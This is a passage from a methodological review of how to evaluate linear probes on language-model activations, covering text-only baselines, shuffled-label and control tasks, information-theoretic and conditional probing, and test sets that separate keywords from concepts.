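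Single features are also easier to inspect than a full probe. Kantamneni and colleagues found one with an AUC of 0.99 for the phrase "living room" in English sentences. On French translations its AUC was 0.64, and it did not respond to the French phrase at all. Another feature separated human text from AI text with an AUC of 0.82, but it responded mainly to full stops. In that dataset the AI texts were more likely to end in a full stop and the human texts in a space. Kantamneni and colleagues note that one can make the same discovery with an ordinary probe by looking at the tokens it scores highest.

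Label efficiency is a second measure. Two sets of activations may both give an AUC of 0.99 after 1,000 labelled texts but differ widely after ten, so the study should plot AUC against the number of labels. Kantamneni and colleagues did this with 2 to 1,024 examples and found no average benefit from autoencoders. Tillman and Mossing did find one from a different method, which adds a question to the input, such as whether the passage contains violence, and probes the resulting activations. *Activation Probes Are Reliable With a Handful of Positive Examples* (2026) is mainly about the scarcity of positive labels. The number of labels should include any for the concept that a method has already trained on.

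The layer at which a concept becomes readable can differ even when peak probe accuracy is the same. *When Probing Accuracy Saturates, Fragility Resolves* (2026) records the first layer where probe accuracy reaches 0.6 and the share of layers that reach that threshold. For one of its datasets, it also requires the probe to beat a text-only baseline by 10 percentage points.

Causal tests measure whether the direction affects the output, and a perfect AUC guarantees very little about that. Agarwal's probe for bureaucratic style, which used the average activation in Llama-3.1-8B, had an AUC of 1.0000. Adding the direction to the activations should have made the model's writing more bureaucratic, but the steering score was −0.095, and a negative score means less of the concept. Each test used only ten prompts, so it is weak evidence about any one concept, but most average effects across the benchmark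 were within 0.05 of zero. Agarwal attributes the weak effects to a fundamental limit of the representation, but a poorly chosen steering strength could also produce them. A study has to steer the unmodified model as well before it can credit a method with better control.

### Easy concepts or easy test sets

Agarwal's benchmark covers 17 concepts in three models, with 37,693 passages. Six concepts had average AUCs above 0.90, while five were, in Agarwal's words, "near chance". This gap may reflect where the passages came from, rather than some concepts being intrinsically easier to separate. The appendix lists the following sources for the six easy concepts.

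| Concept | Positive passages | Negative passages |
|---|---|---|
| Academic tone | Abstracts of scientific papers | Reddit posts |
| Code documentation | Documented Python code | Reddit posts |
| Bureaucratic style | US legislation | Yelp reviews |
| Narrative | Stories from writing prompts | Wikipedia articles |
| Depression | Reddit posts about depression | A different Reddit collection, without depression markers |
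| Planning | wikiHow, Reddit and Yelp | The same three sources, without planning keywords |

For five of the six concepts, the positive and negative passages come from different collections. The source therefore predicts the label perfectly, and a probe can use it as a shortcut, although Agarwal says that separate sources prevent this. For example, a probe that distinguishes legislation from restaurant reviews will have an AUC near 1 whether or not it responds to bureaucratic style. Planning uses the same sources for both classes, but its negatives exclude passages that contain a listed keyword. If a share t of its positive passages contain a listed keyword, a keyword counter has an AUC of ½(1 + t).

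The five hard concepts are hedging, causation, contrast, legal formality and negation density. Their negative examples are the positive passages rewritten to remove or replace the marker words, so the two classes share topics and sources.

The match between AUC and design isn't perfect. Frustration also uses rewrites, yet its AUC is in the middle range. The paper puts conditionality, another rewritten concept, in the middle range too, though its average on Llama is only 0.50. Numerical precision compares scientific abstracts with news but isn't among the easy six. The concepts themselves also differ, since tone runs through a whole passage and causation may depend on a single "because". To separate the effect of the design from that of the concept, researchers would have to swap the designs, for example by testing academic tone on rewrites of the same abstract.

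The low scores need a separate explanation. The AUCs for the four hard concepts with published averages lie between 0.39 and 0.41. Agarwal gives a 95% margin of about 0.03 for one fold, so these values are well below chance. The task should be easy in principle, since counting the benchmark's own marker words would separate most passages from their rewrites.

One possible cause is that the five-fold test may have split pairs across folds. If it assigned passages to folds at random, a held-out passage would have its rewrite in the training data, with the opposite label, about four times in five. Suppose a difference-of-means probe has n training passages per class, and a held-out positive passage has activation h, measured from the overall average. Its rewrite has almost the same activation but is labelled negative, so it adds about −h/n to the probe's weights w and lowers the held-out passage's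 score by about |h|²/n. The same effect raises a held-out negative passage's score by about the same amount. Unless the marker words change the activation enough to outweigh this, the probe scores the negative passage in each pair above the positive one.

A classifier that copied the label of the most similar training passage would be wrong on the 80% of passages whose partner is in the training data and right on half of the rest, giving an AUC of 0.10. This mechanism is an inference from the design and the scores, and keeping each pair in one fold would test it. If it is correct, the AUCs don't support Agarwal's conclusion that the models represent these concepts poorly.

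Agarwal's comparison of linear and nonlinear probes is inconclusive because two of its reported results can't both be right. Agarwal trains a small neural network on the same folds as the linear probe and calls a concept nonlinear if the network's AUC is at least 0.03 higher. The paper lists legal formality and negation density among the nonlinear concepts in two models, but also reports that the network did worse than the linear probe on all five hard concepts, by 0.008 to 0.18. The worse performance would fit the explanation from split pairs, because a more flexible classifier is better at memorising the training passages.

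In general, if a network clearly outperforms a linear probe on held-out texts, the activations contain information that a flat boundary misses. Barin-Pacela and colleagues explain how this can happen when a model stores more concepts than it has dimensions. Ignoring constant factors, their formulas give about 920 dimensions for nonlinear recovery of a million concepts with 100 active at once, and about 20,000 for linear recovery. Many models have around 4,096 dimensions, which is between the two. If the network does no better than the probe, that is weaker evidence that no such information exists, because the network may have had too few texts to learn from.

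*Conceptors for Semantic Steering* (Triantafyllopoulos, Cho and colleagues, 2026) provides a more direct comparison, because it used the same three models to probe one concept on two datasets. For depression, the AUC was between 0.96 and 0.99 on Reddit posts and between 0.60 and 0.64 on a clinical dataset. The paper suggests that the concept may be too diffuse in the clinical texts or the dataset too noisy. In either case, the AUC applies only to a particular combination of model, texts and labels. Researchers testing a new method therefore have to measure separability in the unmodified activations on their own texts, and can't use another paper's result for the same concept as their baseline.

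## How much the words and the probe explain by themselves

Suppose an illness probe on the unmodified activations has an AUC of 0.97. A classifier that counts words might do as well without any language model. The probe might also have learned the task from its training labels, using little from the activations except which words are present. Several controls test for these possibilities. The quickest takes minutes on a laptop, while others require training many more probes.

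### Classifiers that use only the text

A text-only baseline learns from the same texts and labels as the probe but doesn't use the activations. The simplest version represents each text by its word counts and fits a logistic regression to them. TF-IDF, short for "term frequency–inverse document frequency", adjusts the counts to give common words less weight. In its basic form, it multiplies each count by log(N/n), where N is the number of texts and n is the number that contain the word. Among 1,000 clinic notes, the count for a word that appears in 10 notes is multiplied by 4.6, and the count for a word that appears in 900 is multiplied by 0.1.

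Word counts ignore order, but adding n-grams (sequences of n words or characters) recovers some of it. Word pairs such as "no fever" and "cold soup" then have their own weights, so even a text-only classifier can learn simple negations and common uses of a word sense.

Sentence embeddings make a baseline that is harder to beat. A separate neural network turns each text into one vector, giving similar vectors to texts with similar meanings, and a logistic regression classifies the texts from those vectors. This baseline can therefore handle paraphrases. If the probe does no better, its AUC is not evidence of anything particular to the model under study, although that model may still represent the concept.

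Lee and Kondor (2026), in *Deep Minds and Shallow Probes*, compared probes for four concepts with a TF-IDF classifier that used single words and word pairs. They trained the probes on Qwen-2.5-7B and transferred them to other models. For each transfer, they ran unlabelled texts through Qwen and the other model and fitted a linear map between the parts of the activations that the probes use.

| Concept | Text only | Original probe, Qwen-7B | Transferred to Qwen-3B | Transferred to Mistral-7B |
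|---|---|---|---|---|
| Toxicity | 0.903 | 0.976 | 0.952 | 0.926 |
| Jailbreaking | 0.981 | 0.974 | 0.932 | 0.669 |
| Sentiment | 0.834 | 0.975 | 0.966 | 0.972 |
| Moderation | 0.874 | 0.890 | 0.836 | 0.820 |

For jailbreaking (attempts to talk a model out of its safety rules), the text-only classifier did better than every probe. Every jailbreaking prompt in the test set contained at least one of the classifier's 50 most predictive words. The transfer may have lost information about jailbreaking, so Mistral's score of 0.669 doesn't show that Mistral represents jailbreaking poorly. Testing that would require training a probe on Mistral's own activations.

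Lee and Kondor stress that the transferred probes needed no labels for the target model, whereas the text-only classifier for toxicity used about 5,000. This overstates the probes' advantage, because the original probes also needed labelled texts. A text-only classifier trained on those texts would work with any model without a transfer, since the labels describe the texts and don't depend on the model.

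### What a tie and a gap leave open

A probe and a text-only classifier can have the same AUC but make different mistakes, so equal AUCs don't show that the probe detects words. In the example of the 1,000 clinic notes, the keyword counter has an AUC of 0.80 against the concept labels. Suppose a probe flags 200 of the 350 ill notes with a keyword, all 150 ill notes without one, and 50 healthy notes without one. It flags 70% of the ill notes and 10% of the healthy ones, the same rates as the keyword counter, so its AUC is also 0.80.

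| | AUC, all notes | AUC, notes with a keyword | AUC, notes without a keyword |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keyword counter | 0.80 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| Probe | 0.80 | 0.79 | 0.94 |

The probe separates ill from healthy patients within both groups, which the keyword counter can't do at all. Lee and Kondor report a milder, real case. When they balanced the vocabulary of the two classes in a toxicity test set, the text-only classifier fell to 0.706 and the probe transferred to Qwen-3B fell to 0.852, so the probe's lead grew from 0.05 to 0.15. For jailbreaking, the text-only classifier stayed ahead on the balanced set, at 0.828 against 0.778.

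A gap in the probe's favour is also ambiguous, because the baseline may lack training data. The text-only classifier for toxicity had an AUC of 0.836 when trained on 500 labels and about 0.90 when trained on all of them. The same transferred probe would lead the first classifier by 0.12 and the second by 0.05.

A TF-IDF classifier can't use the word "dreadful" if it never appears in the training texts. A language model has already learned similar vectors for "dreadful" and "awful", so a probe trained on texts with "awful" can respond correctly to both. This advantage concerns vocabulary rather than the meaning of whole sentences. A probe on the averaged starting vectors has the same advantage, so that probe is a useful second baseline.

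Some of the large gap for sentiment probably reflects a shortage of labels. The AUC of Lee and Kondor's word-count classifier was still rising quickly as labels were added, from 0.710 with 500 to 0.845 with all of them. Lee and Kondor attribute the gap to phrases such as "not bad", which they say word counts cannot capture, but their classifier included word pairs, so "not bad" could have a weight of its own.

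Even if a probe outperforms a well-trained baseline, this only shows that the probe uses something the baseline's features lack. That could be the concept, but it could also be a topic, a writing style or a format.

A text-only baseline is most informative when it scores near chance or unexpectedly high. In *Excess Separability*, Braun (2026) studied probes meant to detect whether a model had seen benchmark questions during training. On WikiMIA, a dataset that separates seen from unseen texts by date, a text-only classifier that never used the model under study was about 86% accurate. A high probe score on WikiMIA therefore can't establish that the model remembers the texts. The same kind of classifier was 51% accurate on a benchmark file that other researchers had split at random before training a model on one part, so surface differences could do little to raise a probe's score on that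 file.

### Shuffled labels

The next control reuses the activations but gives the probe meaningless labels. The researcher shuffles the labels among the texts, trains a new probe and computes its AUC on held-out texts, whose labels are also shuffled. Repeating this many times gives the range of AUCs to expect when there is nothing to learn. The p-value is

p = (1 + number of shuffles that score at least as high as the real labels) / (1 + number of shuffles)

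With 999 shuffles, the smallest possible p-value is 0.001.

Each shuffle should repeat the whole procedure, including the choice of layer. With 100 positive and 100 negative test texts, a useless probe's AUC has a standard deviation of about 0.04. If the researcher reports the best of 32 layers and the layers' scores are independent, the reported AUC averages about 0.58. Scores from real layers are correlated, so the true average is lower. Shuffling estimates it without assuming how the scores are correlated.

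Retraining the probe for every shuffle led to fewer false positives in Braun's simulations than resampling the test items and keeping the fitted probe fixed. When there was no real effect, the test with retraining gave a false positive in 2.0% to 2.5% of cases, compared with 3.0% to 8.7% for the test with a fixed probe.

Retraining on shuffled labels can be fast. In ridge regression, a linear method that penalises large weights, the predictions are a fixed matrix multiplied by the labels, so the computer can calculate the matrix once and reuse it for every shuffle. With 1,000 items per class, Braun ran 2,000 shuffles in 2.4 seconds after 6.5 seconds of preparation, and estimated that ordinary retraining would take 1.9 hours.

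Comparing a probe's score with its score on shuffled labels can rule out chance as the explanation, but not keywords. Shuffling breaks the labels' connection to the word "fever" as well as to illness, so a probe that detects only "fever" will score much higher on the real labels than on shuffled ones.

### Control tasks and selectivity

Hewitt and Liang designed a control task that a probe can learn, but only by memorising words. They studied part-of-speech tagging, in which the probe assigns one of 45 tags, such as noun or verb, to each word in a sentence. For the control, they gave each word in the vocabulary a random tag and used it wherever the word appeared, so "cold" might always be tagged as a verb and "soup" as an adverb. Unlike shuffled labels, these carry over to new sentences because each word keeps its tag.

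They then defined

selectivity = accuracy on the real task − accuracy on the control task

A probe with high selectivity does well on the real task but is poor at memorising arbitrary tags. The table gives results for the first layer of ELMo, a language model from 2018. The neural network probes have one hidden layer of the stated size. The smaller linear probe's weight matrix is restricted to rank 10, so the probe can use only ten directions in the activations.

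| Probe | Real task | Control task | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 97.2% | 71.2% | 26.0 |
| Linear, rank 10 | 97.0% | 64.0% | 33.0 |
| Neural network, 1,000 units | 97.3% | 92.8% | 4.5 |
| Neural network, 10 units | 97.2% | 80.6% | 16.6 |

The four probes have almost the same accuracy. But the larger network can also learn random tags for most words, so its 97.3% accuracy is weaker evidence of how ELMo represents grammar. Hewitt and Liang found that dropout, a common way to constrain a network by randomly switching off units during training, did not reliably improve selectivity, but that smaller hidden layers and penalties on large weights could.

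Selectivity doesn't show whether a probe has merely learned to detect keywords. The control task tests whether a probe can memorise arbitrary labels for thousands of words, whereas detecting a keyword list requires memorising only a few. With a vocabulary of 10,000 words, a random yes-or-no label for every word takes 10,000 bits to record, but a list of three words takes only about 37. A linear probe may fail the control task and still detect the keywords perfectly. Its selectivity would then be high, and a researcher could mistake a keyword detector for a good probe of illness.

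A more relevant control would use random keyword lists. The researcher could draw many sets of three words that are about as frequent as "cold", "fever" and "flu", label the texts by each set, and train a probe on each labeling. If these probes typically have an AUC of 0.97, then the same AUC on the illness list can be explained without a concept of illness. This control takes little extra work, since it reuses the activations and needs no human labels.

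### Does a control task measure the probe?

Hewitt and Liang assume that accuracy on random tags comes from the probe rather than from the activations. Li, Cotterell and Sachan (2022), in *Probing via Prompting*, tested this by repeating the control task on a copy of GPT-2 with random weights. They compared two ordinary probes with a prompting method, which trains a sequence of vectors placed before the input and takes the model's next-token prediction as the answer.

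| Method | Real task | Control task | Selectivity | Real task, random GPT-2 | Control task, random GPT-2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prompting | 94.3% | 74.5% | 19.8 | 13.1% | 7.7% |
| Neural network | 94.0% | 69.6% | 24.4 | 47.9% | 45.7% |
| Logistic regression | 89.6% | 48.8% | 40.8 | 38.8% | 35.8% |

Every method did worse on the control task when GPT-2 had random weights, so control accuracy depends partly on how easily a method can recover each word's identity from the activations. The two kinds of control also give conflicting results for prompting. It has the lowest selectivity, but on the random model it barely beats always guessing the most common tag (12.6%), which suggests that it learns very little of the task by itself.

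Hewitt and Liang had already noticed a related problem when comparing layers. A linear probe was slightly more accurate on ELMo's first layer than on its second (97.2% against 96.6%) but less selective (26.0 against 31.4). They suggested that word identity may be easier to read from the first layer. Selectivity is therefore a reasonable way to compare probes on the same activations, but differences in selectivity between layers or models are hard to interpret.

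### The argument from information theory

Pimentel, Valvoda and colleagues (2020), in *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure*, reject the distinction between a probe that extracts information and one that learns the task. They argue that probing should estimate mutual information, the amount by which knowing the activation R reduces uncertainty about the label T:

I(T; R) = H(T) − H(T | R)

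Here H(T) is the uncertainty about the label before anyone looks at the activation, and H(T | R) is the uncertainty that remains afterwards. If half the clinic notes describe an ill patient, H(T) is 1 bit. A probe's average loss, measured as −log₂ of the probability it gives the correct label, can't be lower than H(T | R), apart from sampling error. So if the loss is 0.4 bits, the activations contain at least 0.6 bits of information about the label. If a more complex probe lowers the loss to 0.3 bits on new texts, this lower bound rises to 0.7 bits. On this view, researchers should always use the best probe they can train.

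The argument is correct for mutual information, but it implies that mutual information is a poor measure of a model. The activations are computed from the text, so they can't contain more information about the label than the text does. Pimentel and colleagues show that, under a mild assumption, the activations contain exactly as much. An ideal probe would then give every layer of a trained or random network the same score. Pimentel and colleagues accept this consequence, question whether probing is well founded, and call for a formal definition of how easy information is to extract.

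They also propose comparing the activations with a reduced version of themselves. A control function c discards part of the activation, for example by keeping only the word's identity, and the gain is

gain = I(T; R) − I(T; c(R))

For part-of-speech tags, estimates from the model BERT exceeded those from a word-identity baseline in only five of 11 languages. For the grammatical relation between two words, BERT exceeded the baseline in every language, but by at most 12%. Pimentel and colleagues conclude that words alone determine most parts of speech, so tagging is a rather uninformative test. One could apply the same idea to illness by defining c to keep only whether a text contains a keyword.

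Zhu and Rudzicz (2020), in *An information theoretic view on selecting linguistic probes*, defend Hewitt and Liang's distinction by splitting the loss into three parts:

loss = H(T) − I(T; R) + error of the probe

The last term measures how far the probe's predicted probabilities are from the correct ones. Zhu and Rudzicz point out that a low loss can come from informative activations or from a small probe error. This is a good argument about comparisons, since one layer can have a lower loss than another only because its probe fits better. It is less convincing for a single probe, because the error can't be negative, so a low loss always requires informative activations.

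Zhu and Rudzicz also claim that control tasks and control functions are nearly equivalent ways of choosing a probe. Their derivation assumes that control labels are independent of the activations, but Hewitt and Liang's random tags aren't, because they depend on the word. The measurements don't support the claim either. Across more than 10,000 probe settings, the rank correlation between selectivity and estimated gain was 0.16 in English, 0.09 in French and 0.14 in Spanish. Zhu and Rudzicz call this high agreement because other pairs of criteria had similarly low correlations, but the two criteria would often lead researchers to choose different probes.

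### Measuring the effort of learning the labels

In *Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length*, Voita and Titov (2020) measure both how well a trained probe predicts the labels and how hard the labels are to learn. They imagine that Alice and Bob both have the activations, but only Alice has the labels. She wants to send the labels to Bob in as few bits as possible.

In their online code, Alice sends the first block of labels without a probe. Both then train the same probe on that block. The probe's predictions let Alice send the next block in fewer bits, because an outcome with predicted probability q takes −log₂ q bits. They retrain on everything sent so far and continue. With K classes and a first block of t₁ labels, the total is

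codelength = t₁ log₂ K + sum of −log₂ q over all later labels

Suppose 1,000 notes have yes-or-no labels. The first 100 labels take 1 bit each to encode, the next 100 take 0.5, the next 200 take 0.3 and the last 600 take 0.2. The total is 330 bits instead of 1,000. A probe that needed more examples to reach the same final quality would have a longer code.

Voita and Titov applied this to Hewitt and Liang's tasks, using a neural network with two hidden layers as the probe. Codelengths are in thousands of bits.

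| ELMo layer | Accuracy, real tags | Accuracy, random tags | Codelength, real tags | Codelength, random tags |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (embeddings) | 93.7% | 96.3% | 173 | 302 |
| 1 | 97.5% | 91.9% | 96 | 515 |
| 2 | 97.3% | 89.4% | 115 | 717 |

In layer 1, the probe's accuracies on the real and random tags differ by less than six points, but encoding the random tags takes more than five times as many bits. On the embeddings, the probe is more accurate on the random tags, but the real tags still have the shorter code. A second method, which directly counts the bits needed to send the probe's weights, gave similar results. Voita and Titov also report that codelengths changed less than accuracies when they varied the probe's size, so researchers have less reason to search for a suitably selective probe.

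This measure fails on keyword labels for the same reason that selectivity does. A rule that depends on three words is very easy to learn, so the code will be short. A short code shows that the labels are easy to predict from the activations, but it doesn't show that they describe illness.

### Conditional probing

A researcher can find out what the activations add to the keywords by giving the probe both. Hewitt, Ethayarajh and colleagues (2021) developed this approach in *Conditional probing* from a theory of usable information. They object to mutual information because it ignores the work needed to extract an answer. An encrypted document has the same mutual information with its topic as the readable original, but only the original is useful to a reader without the key. A language model can similarly make information easier to use without adding any.

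Usable information depends on a chosen family of classifiers V, such as all linear probes. Let H_V(Y | R) be the lowest average loss that any classifier in V can reach when predicting the label Y from R. With B as the baseline features and h as the activation, the usable information that h adds to B is

I_V(h → Y | B) = H_V(Y | B) − H_V(Y | B, h)

The procedure needs two probes:

1. Train a probe on B alone and measure its loss on held-out texts.
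2. Train a probe on B and h together, measure its loss on the same texts, and subtract it from the first loss.

For the clinic, B can be a single number that is 1 if a note contains a listed word and 0 otherwise. The second probe then computes w·h + vB + b, where v is the weight on the keyword indicator. Using one indicator per word is better, because "flu" is stronger evidence of illness than "cold". Any penalty on large weights should exclude the indicators, since the joint probe may otherwise give them too little weight.

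The usual alternative is to train one probe on h and another on B, and subtract their scores. This can miss what the activations add. In the clinic example with two equal AUCs, the keyword indicator and the probe's flag each explain 0.30 of the 1 bit of uncertainty about illness, so subtraction gives zero. But together they leave only 0.32 bits of uncertainty, compared with 0.70 for the keyword indicator alone, so conditional probing would attribute 0.38 bits to the activations. The two combined have an AUC of 0.94, compared with 0.80 for each alone.

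This calculation uses concept labels. With keyword labels, B already determines Y, so H_V(Y | B) is zero and activations can't add any information about Y. So conditional probing removes the keywords' contribution to the score, but it can't correct the labels.

Hewitt and colleagues used conditional probing to compare layers, with ELMo's embeddings as the baseline. When they subtracted the baseline's score from each layer's score, the two later layers had 0.20 and 0.16 bits of usable information about coarse parts of speech beyond the baseline. With conditional probing, they had 0.22 and 0.20 bits. Half of the apparent decline between the layers therefore came from information already available in the embeddings. RoBERTa, a newer model, showed a similar pattern for parts of speech. For named entities and sentiment, conditioning did not change the trend across its layers.

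A positive result still doesn't identify the concept. The activations may improve the prediction by adding information about length, if ill patients' notes are longer, or about an unlisted word such as "influenza". The researcher can add such features to B, but only after thinking of them. The estimate also contains sampling error. A joint probe with thousands of weights can overfit and do worse on held-out texts than the keywords alone, which makes the estimate negative even though the true value can't be.

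### The error in the baseline

Braun's study shows that subtracting an estimated baseline can give badly misleading results. The obvious way to measure memorisation was to subtract the accuracy of a classifier trained on surface features from the probe's accuracy. In simulations with no memorisation, a test of the largest such difference across layers gave a false positive 3% of the time when the baseline had 96 features, but 99% of the time when it had 1,200. The larger baseline was harder to fit, so its accuracy fell from 0.65 to 0.57 and the probe seemed to have an advantage. Adding thousands of n-grams to a text-only baseline can weaken it in the same way if there are too few training texts.

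Braun therefore tested how the probe's accuracy changed across layers, using weights that sum to zero. The text-only accuracy is the same at every layer, so it cancels. The probe's ability to detect surface differences can still vary by layer, so Braun added a second correction. He divided texts that the model had not trained on into two groups with different surface features, trained probes to separate them, and subtracted the resulting pattern across layers.

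This correction was very noisy. Braun recomputed it with eight random splits in four tests on models deliberately trained on benchmark questions. Its standard deviation was 1.30 to 1.56 times that of the shuffled-label results used to judge significance. If the two sources of error are independent, the total standard deviation is about 1.6 to 1.9 times what the original test assumed. The only significant result had a p-value of 0.0075, which rose to 0.0745 once Braun included the extra error.

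Eight splits give only a rough estimate of a standard deviation, and the four tests used many of the same texts, so the exact ratios are uncertain. The noisy correction was also a pattern across layers rather than the score of a text-only classifier. But any baseline estimated from data has some error. Suppose a probe's AUC and a text-only AUC each have a standard error of 0.02. If the errors are independent, the difference has a standard error of 0.028, so a lead of 0.03 could easily be chance. Testing both classifiers on the same texts usually cancels some of the error. To estimate the error that remains, the researcher should resample the test texts and recompute the difference each time. The researcher should also retrain both classifiers on several training samples, because resampling the test texts alone leaves out the variation from training.

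## Test sets in which the keyword and the concept come apart

In most collections, the keyword and the concept agree too often for a single AUC to show which one a probe measures. Of the 1,000 clinic notes, 800 fit the rule "a keyword means illness". A researcher can tell whether a probe relies on that rule only from the other 200, and so has to examine those notes separately or collect or write more like them.

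### Four kinds of pair

The AUC against concept labels compares each of the 500 notes about ill patients with each of the 500 about healthy ones. A keyword appears in 70% of the first group and 10% of the second, so there are four kinds of pair, depending on whether both notes, only the first, only the second, or neither contains a keyword.

| Ill patient's note | Healthy patient's note | Share of pairs | Keyword counter | Keyword-first probe |
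|---|---|---|---|---|
| Keyword | No keyword | 63% | right | right |
| Keyword | Keyword | 7% | tie | right |
| No keyword | No keyword | 27% | tie | right |
| No keyword | Keyword | 3% | wrong | wrong |

Weighted by these shares, the keyword counter's results give 0.63 + ½(0.07 + 0.27) + 0 = 0.80, as before.

The keyword-first probe in the last column gives 2 points for a keyword and 1 point for illness. An ill patient's note without a keyword scores 1 and a healthy patient's note with a keyword scores 2, so the probe gets every conflict pair (the last row) wrong. Its overall AUC is still 0.97. If the keyword matched the concept in 90% of each class, conflict pairs would make up 1% of all pairs and the probe's AUC would be 0.99.

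Probes that exploit spurious correlations are easy to build. Lysnæs-Larsen, Eggen and Strümke (2025) built some deliberately in *Probing the Probes*, and their accuracy was close to that of standard probes. The paper's metrics, such as segmentation scores, are designed for images, but a text probe can also score well by exploiting a spurious correlation.

A study can report the AUC for each kind of pair without any new data. The conflict AUC is the least precise of the four. In the clinic, it is computed from 150 notes about ill patients and 50 about healthy ones, and a probe that ranked these at random would score between about 0.41 and 0.59 in 95% of tests. With a tenth as many notes, the range would be 0.20 to 0.80, so wide that the AUC would be nearly useless.

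A high conflict AUC isn't enough either; all four AUCs have to be high. In every conflict pair, the ill patient's note is the one without a keyword, so a probe that gives lower scores to notes with a keyword gets every pair right.

### Balancing the four groups

A balanced test set has the same number of texts in each of the four groups, so each kind of pair makes up 25% of the pairs. The keyword counter's AUC falls to 0.50 and the keyword-first probe's to 0.75, while a perfect concept reader's stays at 1. In the clinic, only 50 notes from healthy patients contain a keyword, so a balanced set can have at most 200 notes. Averaging the four AUCs with equal weights gives the same expected result and uses all 1,000 notes, although those 50 notes still limit its precision.

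Balancing the training set changes the probe itself. Suppose that illness shifts a note's average activation by a vector c, and that a keyword shifts it by a vector n. Let ρ be the share of ill patients' notes that contain a keyword and also the share of healthy patients' notes that don't. The keyword then contributes ρn to the average for ill patients and (1 − ρ)n to the average for healthy ones, so the difference of class means is

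w = c + (2ρ − 1)n

Adding a keyword to a note changes its score by w·n, and changing the patient from healthy to ill changes it by w·c. The ratio of the two is

w·n / w·c = [c·n + (2ρ − 1)|n|²] / [|c|² + (2ρ − 1)c·n]

The table gives this ratio when c and n are equally long. If it exceeds 1, the probe gets the average conflict pair wrong.

| ρ | c and n at right angles | Cosine of 0.5 between c and n |
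|---|---|---|
| 0.5 (balanced) | 0 | 0.50 |
| 0.7 | 0.40 | 0.75 |
| 0.9 | 0.80 | 0.93 |

A probe can therefore become sensitive to a keyword either because the keyword correlates with the concept in the training data or because the model represents the two in similar directions. Balancing the training data removes only the first cause.

Mueller, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *From Isolation to Entanglement*, varied the correlation between concepts. They used a grammar to generate sentences with known voice, tense, sentiment and domain, then oversampled combinations such as positive sentiment with science. Probes on two small models, Pythia-70M and Gemma-2-2B, identified the properties about equally well until the correlation reached 0.5, and then got worse. That corresponds to a ρ of 0.75, because the correlation is 2ρ − 1. Mueller and colleagues also note that no method can separate two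 perfectly correlated concepts without further assumptions, but that in theory a couple of exceptions to the correlation are enough to separate them.

A low cosine between c and n does not guarantee that a shortcut is harmless. In *Measuring and Mitigating Shortcut Reliance in Language Models with Probe-Based Representation Entanglement*, Singh (2026) fine-tuned two models with about a billion parameters on data containing a shortcut, and measured the cosine between a probe for the task and a probe for the shortcut. In one experiment, positive film reviews began with "Speaker 1:" and negative ones with "Speaker 2:". Singh describes this shortcut as easy to decode but relatively harmless, because the cosine was close to zero. Yet when 99% of the training reviews had the prefix, Llama's accuracy was 30 points lower on reviews without it than on reviews with it. For another shortcut, word overlap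 between two sentences, the cosine was higher, above 0.1, but the gap was 15 points. The first column of the table shows why a low cosine is no guarantee for probes on a frozen model either.

Balancing requires concept labels and only covers the attributes the researcher has thought of. It can also introduce a new correlation. The clinic has 50 notes on healthy patients that contain a keyword, and 20 of them negate it. These 20 are 4% of all the notes on healthy patients but 20% of those in the balanced set, so a probe trained on the balanced set is more likely to treat every "no" as a sign of health.

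### Holding keywords out of training

A second design trains the probe on texts with some keywords and tests it on texts with others. For example, the training notes might contain "cold" and "fever" while the test notes contain only "flu". A probe that has only memorised the training keywords will fail on the test notes.

Memorising words can account for much of a probe's score. Cao and colleagues describe an experiment by Ravichander and colleagues (2020), who trained a probe to recognise from two activations whether one word names a category that includes the other, as "bird" includes "robin". The probe's accuracy was above 0.90 when the narrower word had appeared in the training data, but below 0.60, close to chance, when neither word had. The test had only 576 pairs, but the difference is far too large to be random variation.

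In their study of such relations, Cao and colleagues therefore split the vocabulary into training and test words before they split the data. They group all forms of a word together, so that "leg" and "legs" can't end up in different sets, and discard every pair that has one word from each set. If a fifth of the words are reserved for testing and pairs combine words at random, 64% of the pairs remain for training, 4% remain for testing, and 32% are discarded. An illness study loses less data, because each note needs only one group of keywords, but it must still remove training notes that contain both "fever" and "flu".

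The probe may also pass this test only because "fever" and "flu" have similar starting vectors, as "awful" and "dreadful" do. So the test set should include healthy patients' notes that contain the held-out word, such as a note about ordering flu vaccine, and the researcher should run the same test on the averaged starting vectors as a baseline.

Failure on held-out keywords is ambiguous too, since a better training set might still produce a good probe from the same activations.

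### Masking the keywords

Researchers can mask the keywords, replacing them with a blank, and test whether the probe still works. Saglam, Kassianik and colleagues (2025), in *Large Language Models Encode Semantics and Alignment in Linearly Separable Representations*, did this with abstracts of papers from six scientific fields. For each of the 15 pairs of fields, they checked whether a flat boundary could separate the last-token activations without error. When nothing was masked, a flat boundary separated every pair in the final layers of Mistral-24B and Llama-3.1-8B.

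Saglam and colleagues then masked words that are rare in general English, raising the threshold step by step. Computer science and electrical engineering stopped being separable at a 10% threshold, while the other pairs remained highly separable up to 50 or 60%. They conclude that information about the field is spread over many implicit cues, such as sentence structure, rather than concentrated in a few keywords.

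The percentages refer to positions on a frequency scale for English words, so a 10% threshold doesn't mask 10% of an abstract. In the paper's example, an abstract on machine learning, it masks one word, "Markovity".

A pair of fields can also lose separability through a small change, because one abstract on the wrong side of the boundary is enough. In the smaller Mistral-7B, computer science and electrical engineering were the only inseparable pair even without masking. Average accuracy over all 15 pairs was 99.77%, so a boundary still classified about 97% of the abstracts from those two fields correctly.

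The test appears to fit and score the boundary on the same abstracts. Each pair of fields has more than 31,000 abstracts, and the activations have at most 5,120 coordinates. By Cover's formula, random labels would almost never be separable at that ratio. With only a few thousand abstracts they could be, and the result would be meaningless. Here the result shows a real difference between the fields' activations, but not how well a probe would classify new abstracts.

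The nature of the difference is less clear at high thresholds. Saglam and colleagues state that a reader can't identify the exact field of their example once the threshold reaches 50%, so the classifier must then be using something other than what a reader would recognise as the topic. It could be using sentence structure, or the number of blanks if some fields use more rare words than others. The method also leaves in any word that is common in general English but mainly used in one of the two fields. A text-only classifier trained on the masked abstracts would help decide between these explanations.

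The same problem can be worse in an illness study. If the researcher masks only "cold", "fever" and "flu", blanks appear in exactly the notes that had a keyword. Counting blanks then gives an AUC of 0.80, the same as counting keywords. To prevent this, the researcher has to mask other words too, so that blanks are equally common in notes with and without a keyword.

Masking can remove the concept along with the keyword. "High fever since Sunday" becomes "High ___ since Sunday", which might not be about illness at all, so a low probe score may be correct. Labellers should therefore read the masked notes, and the test should include only the notes they can still label. Blanks are also unusual text for most current language models, so the activations may change for reasons unrelated to illness.

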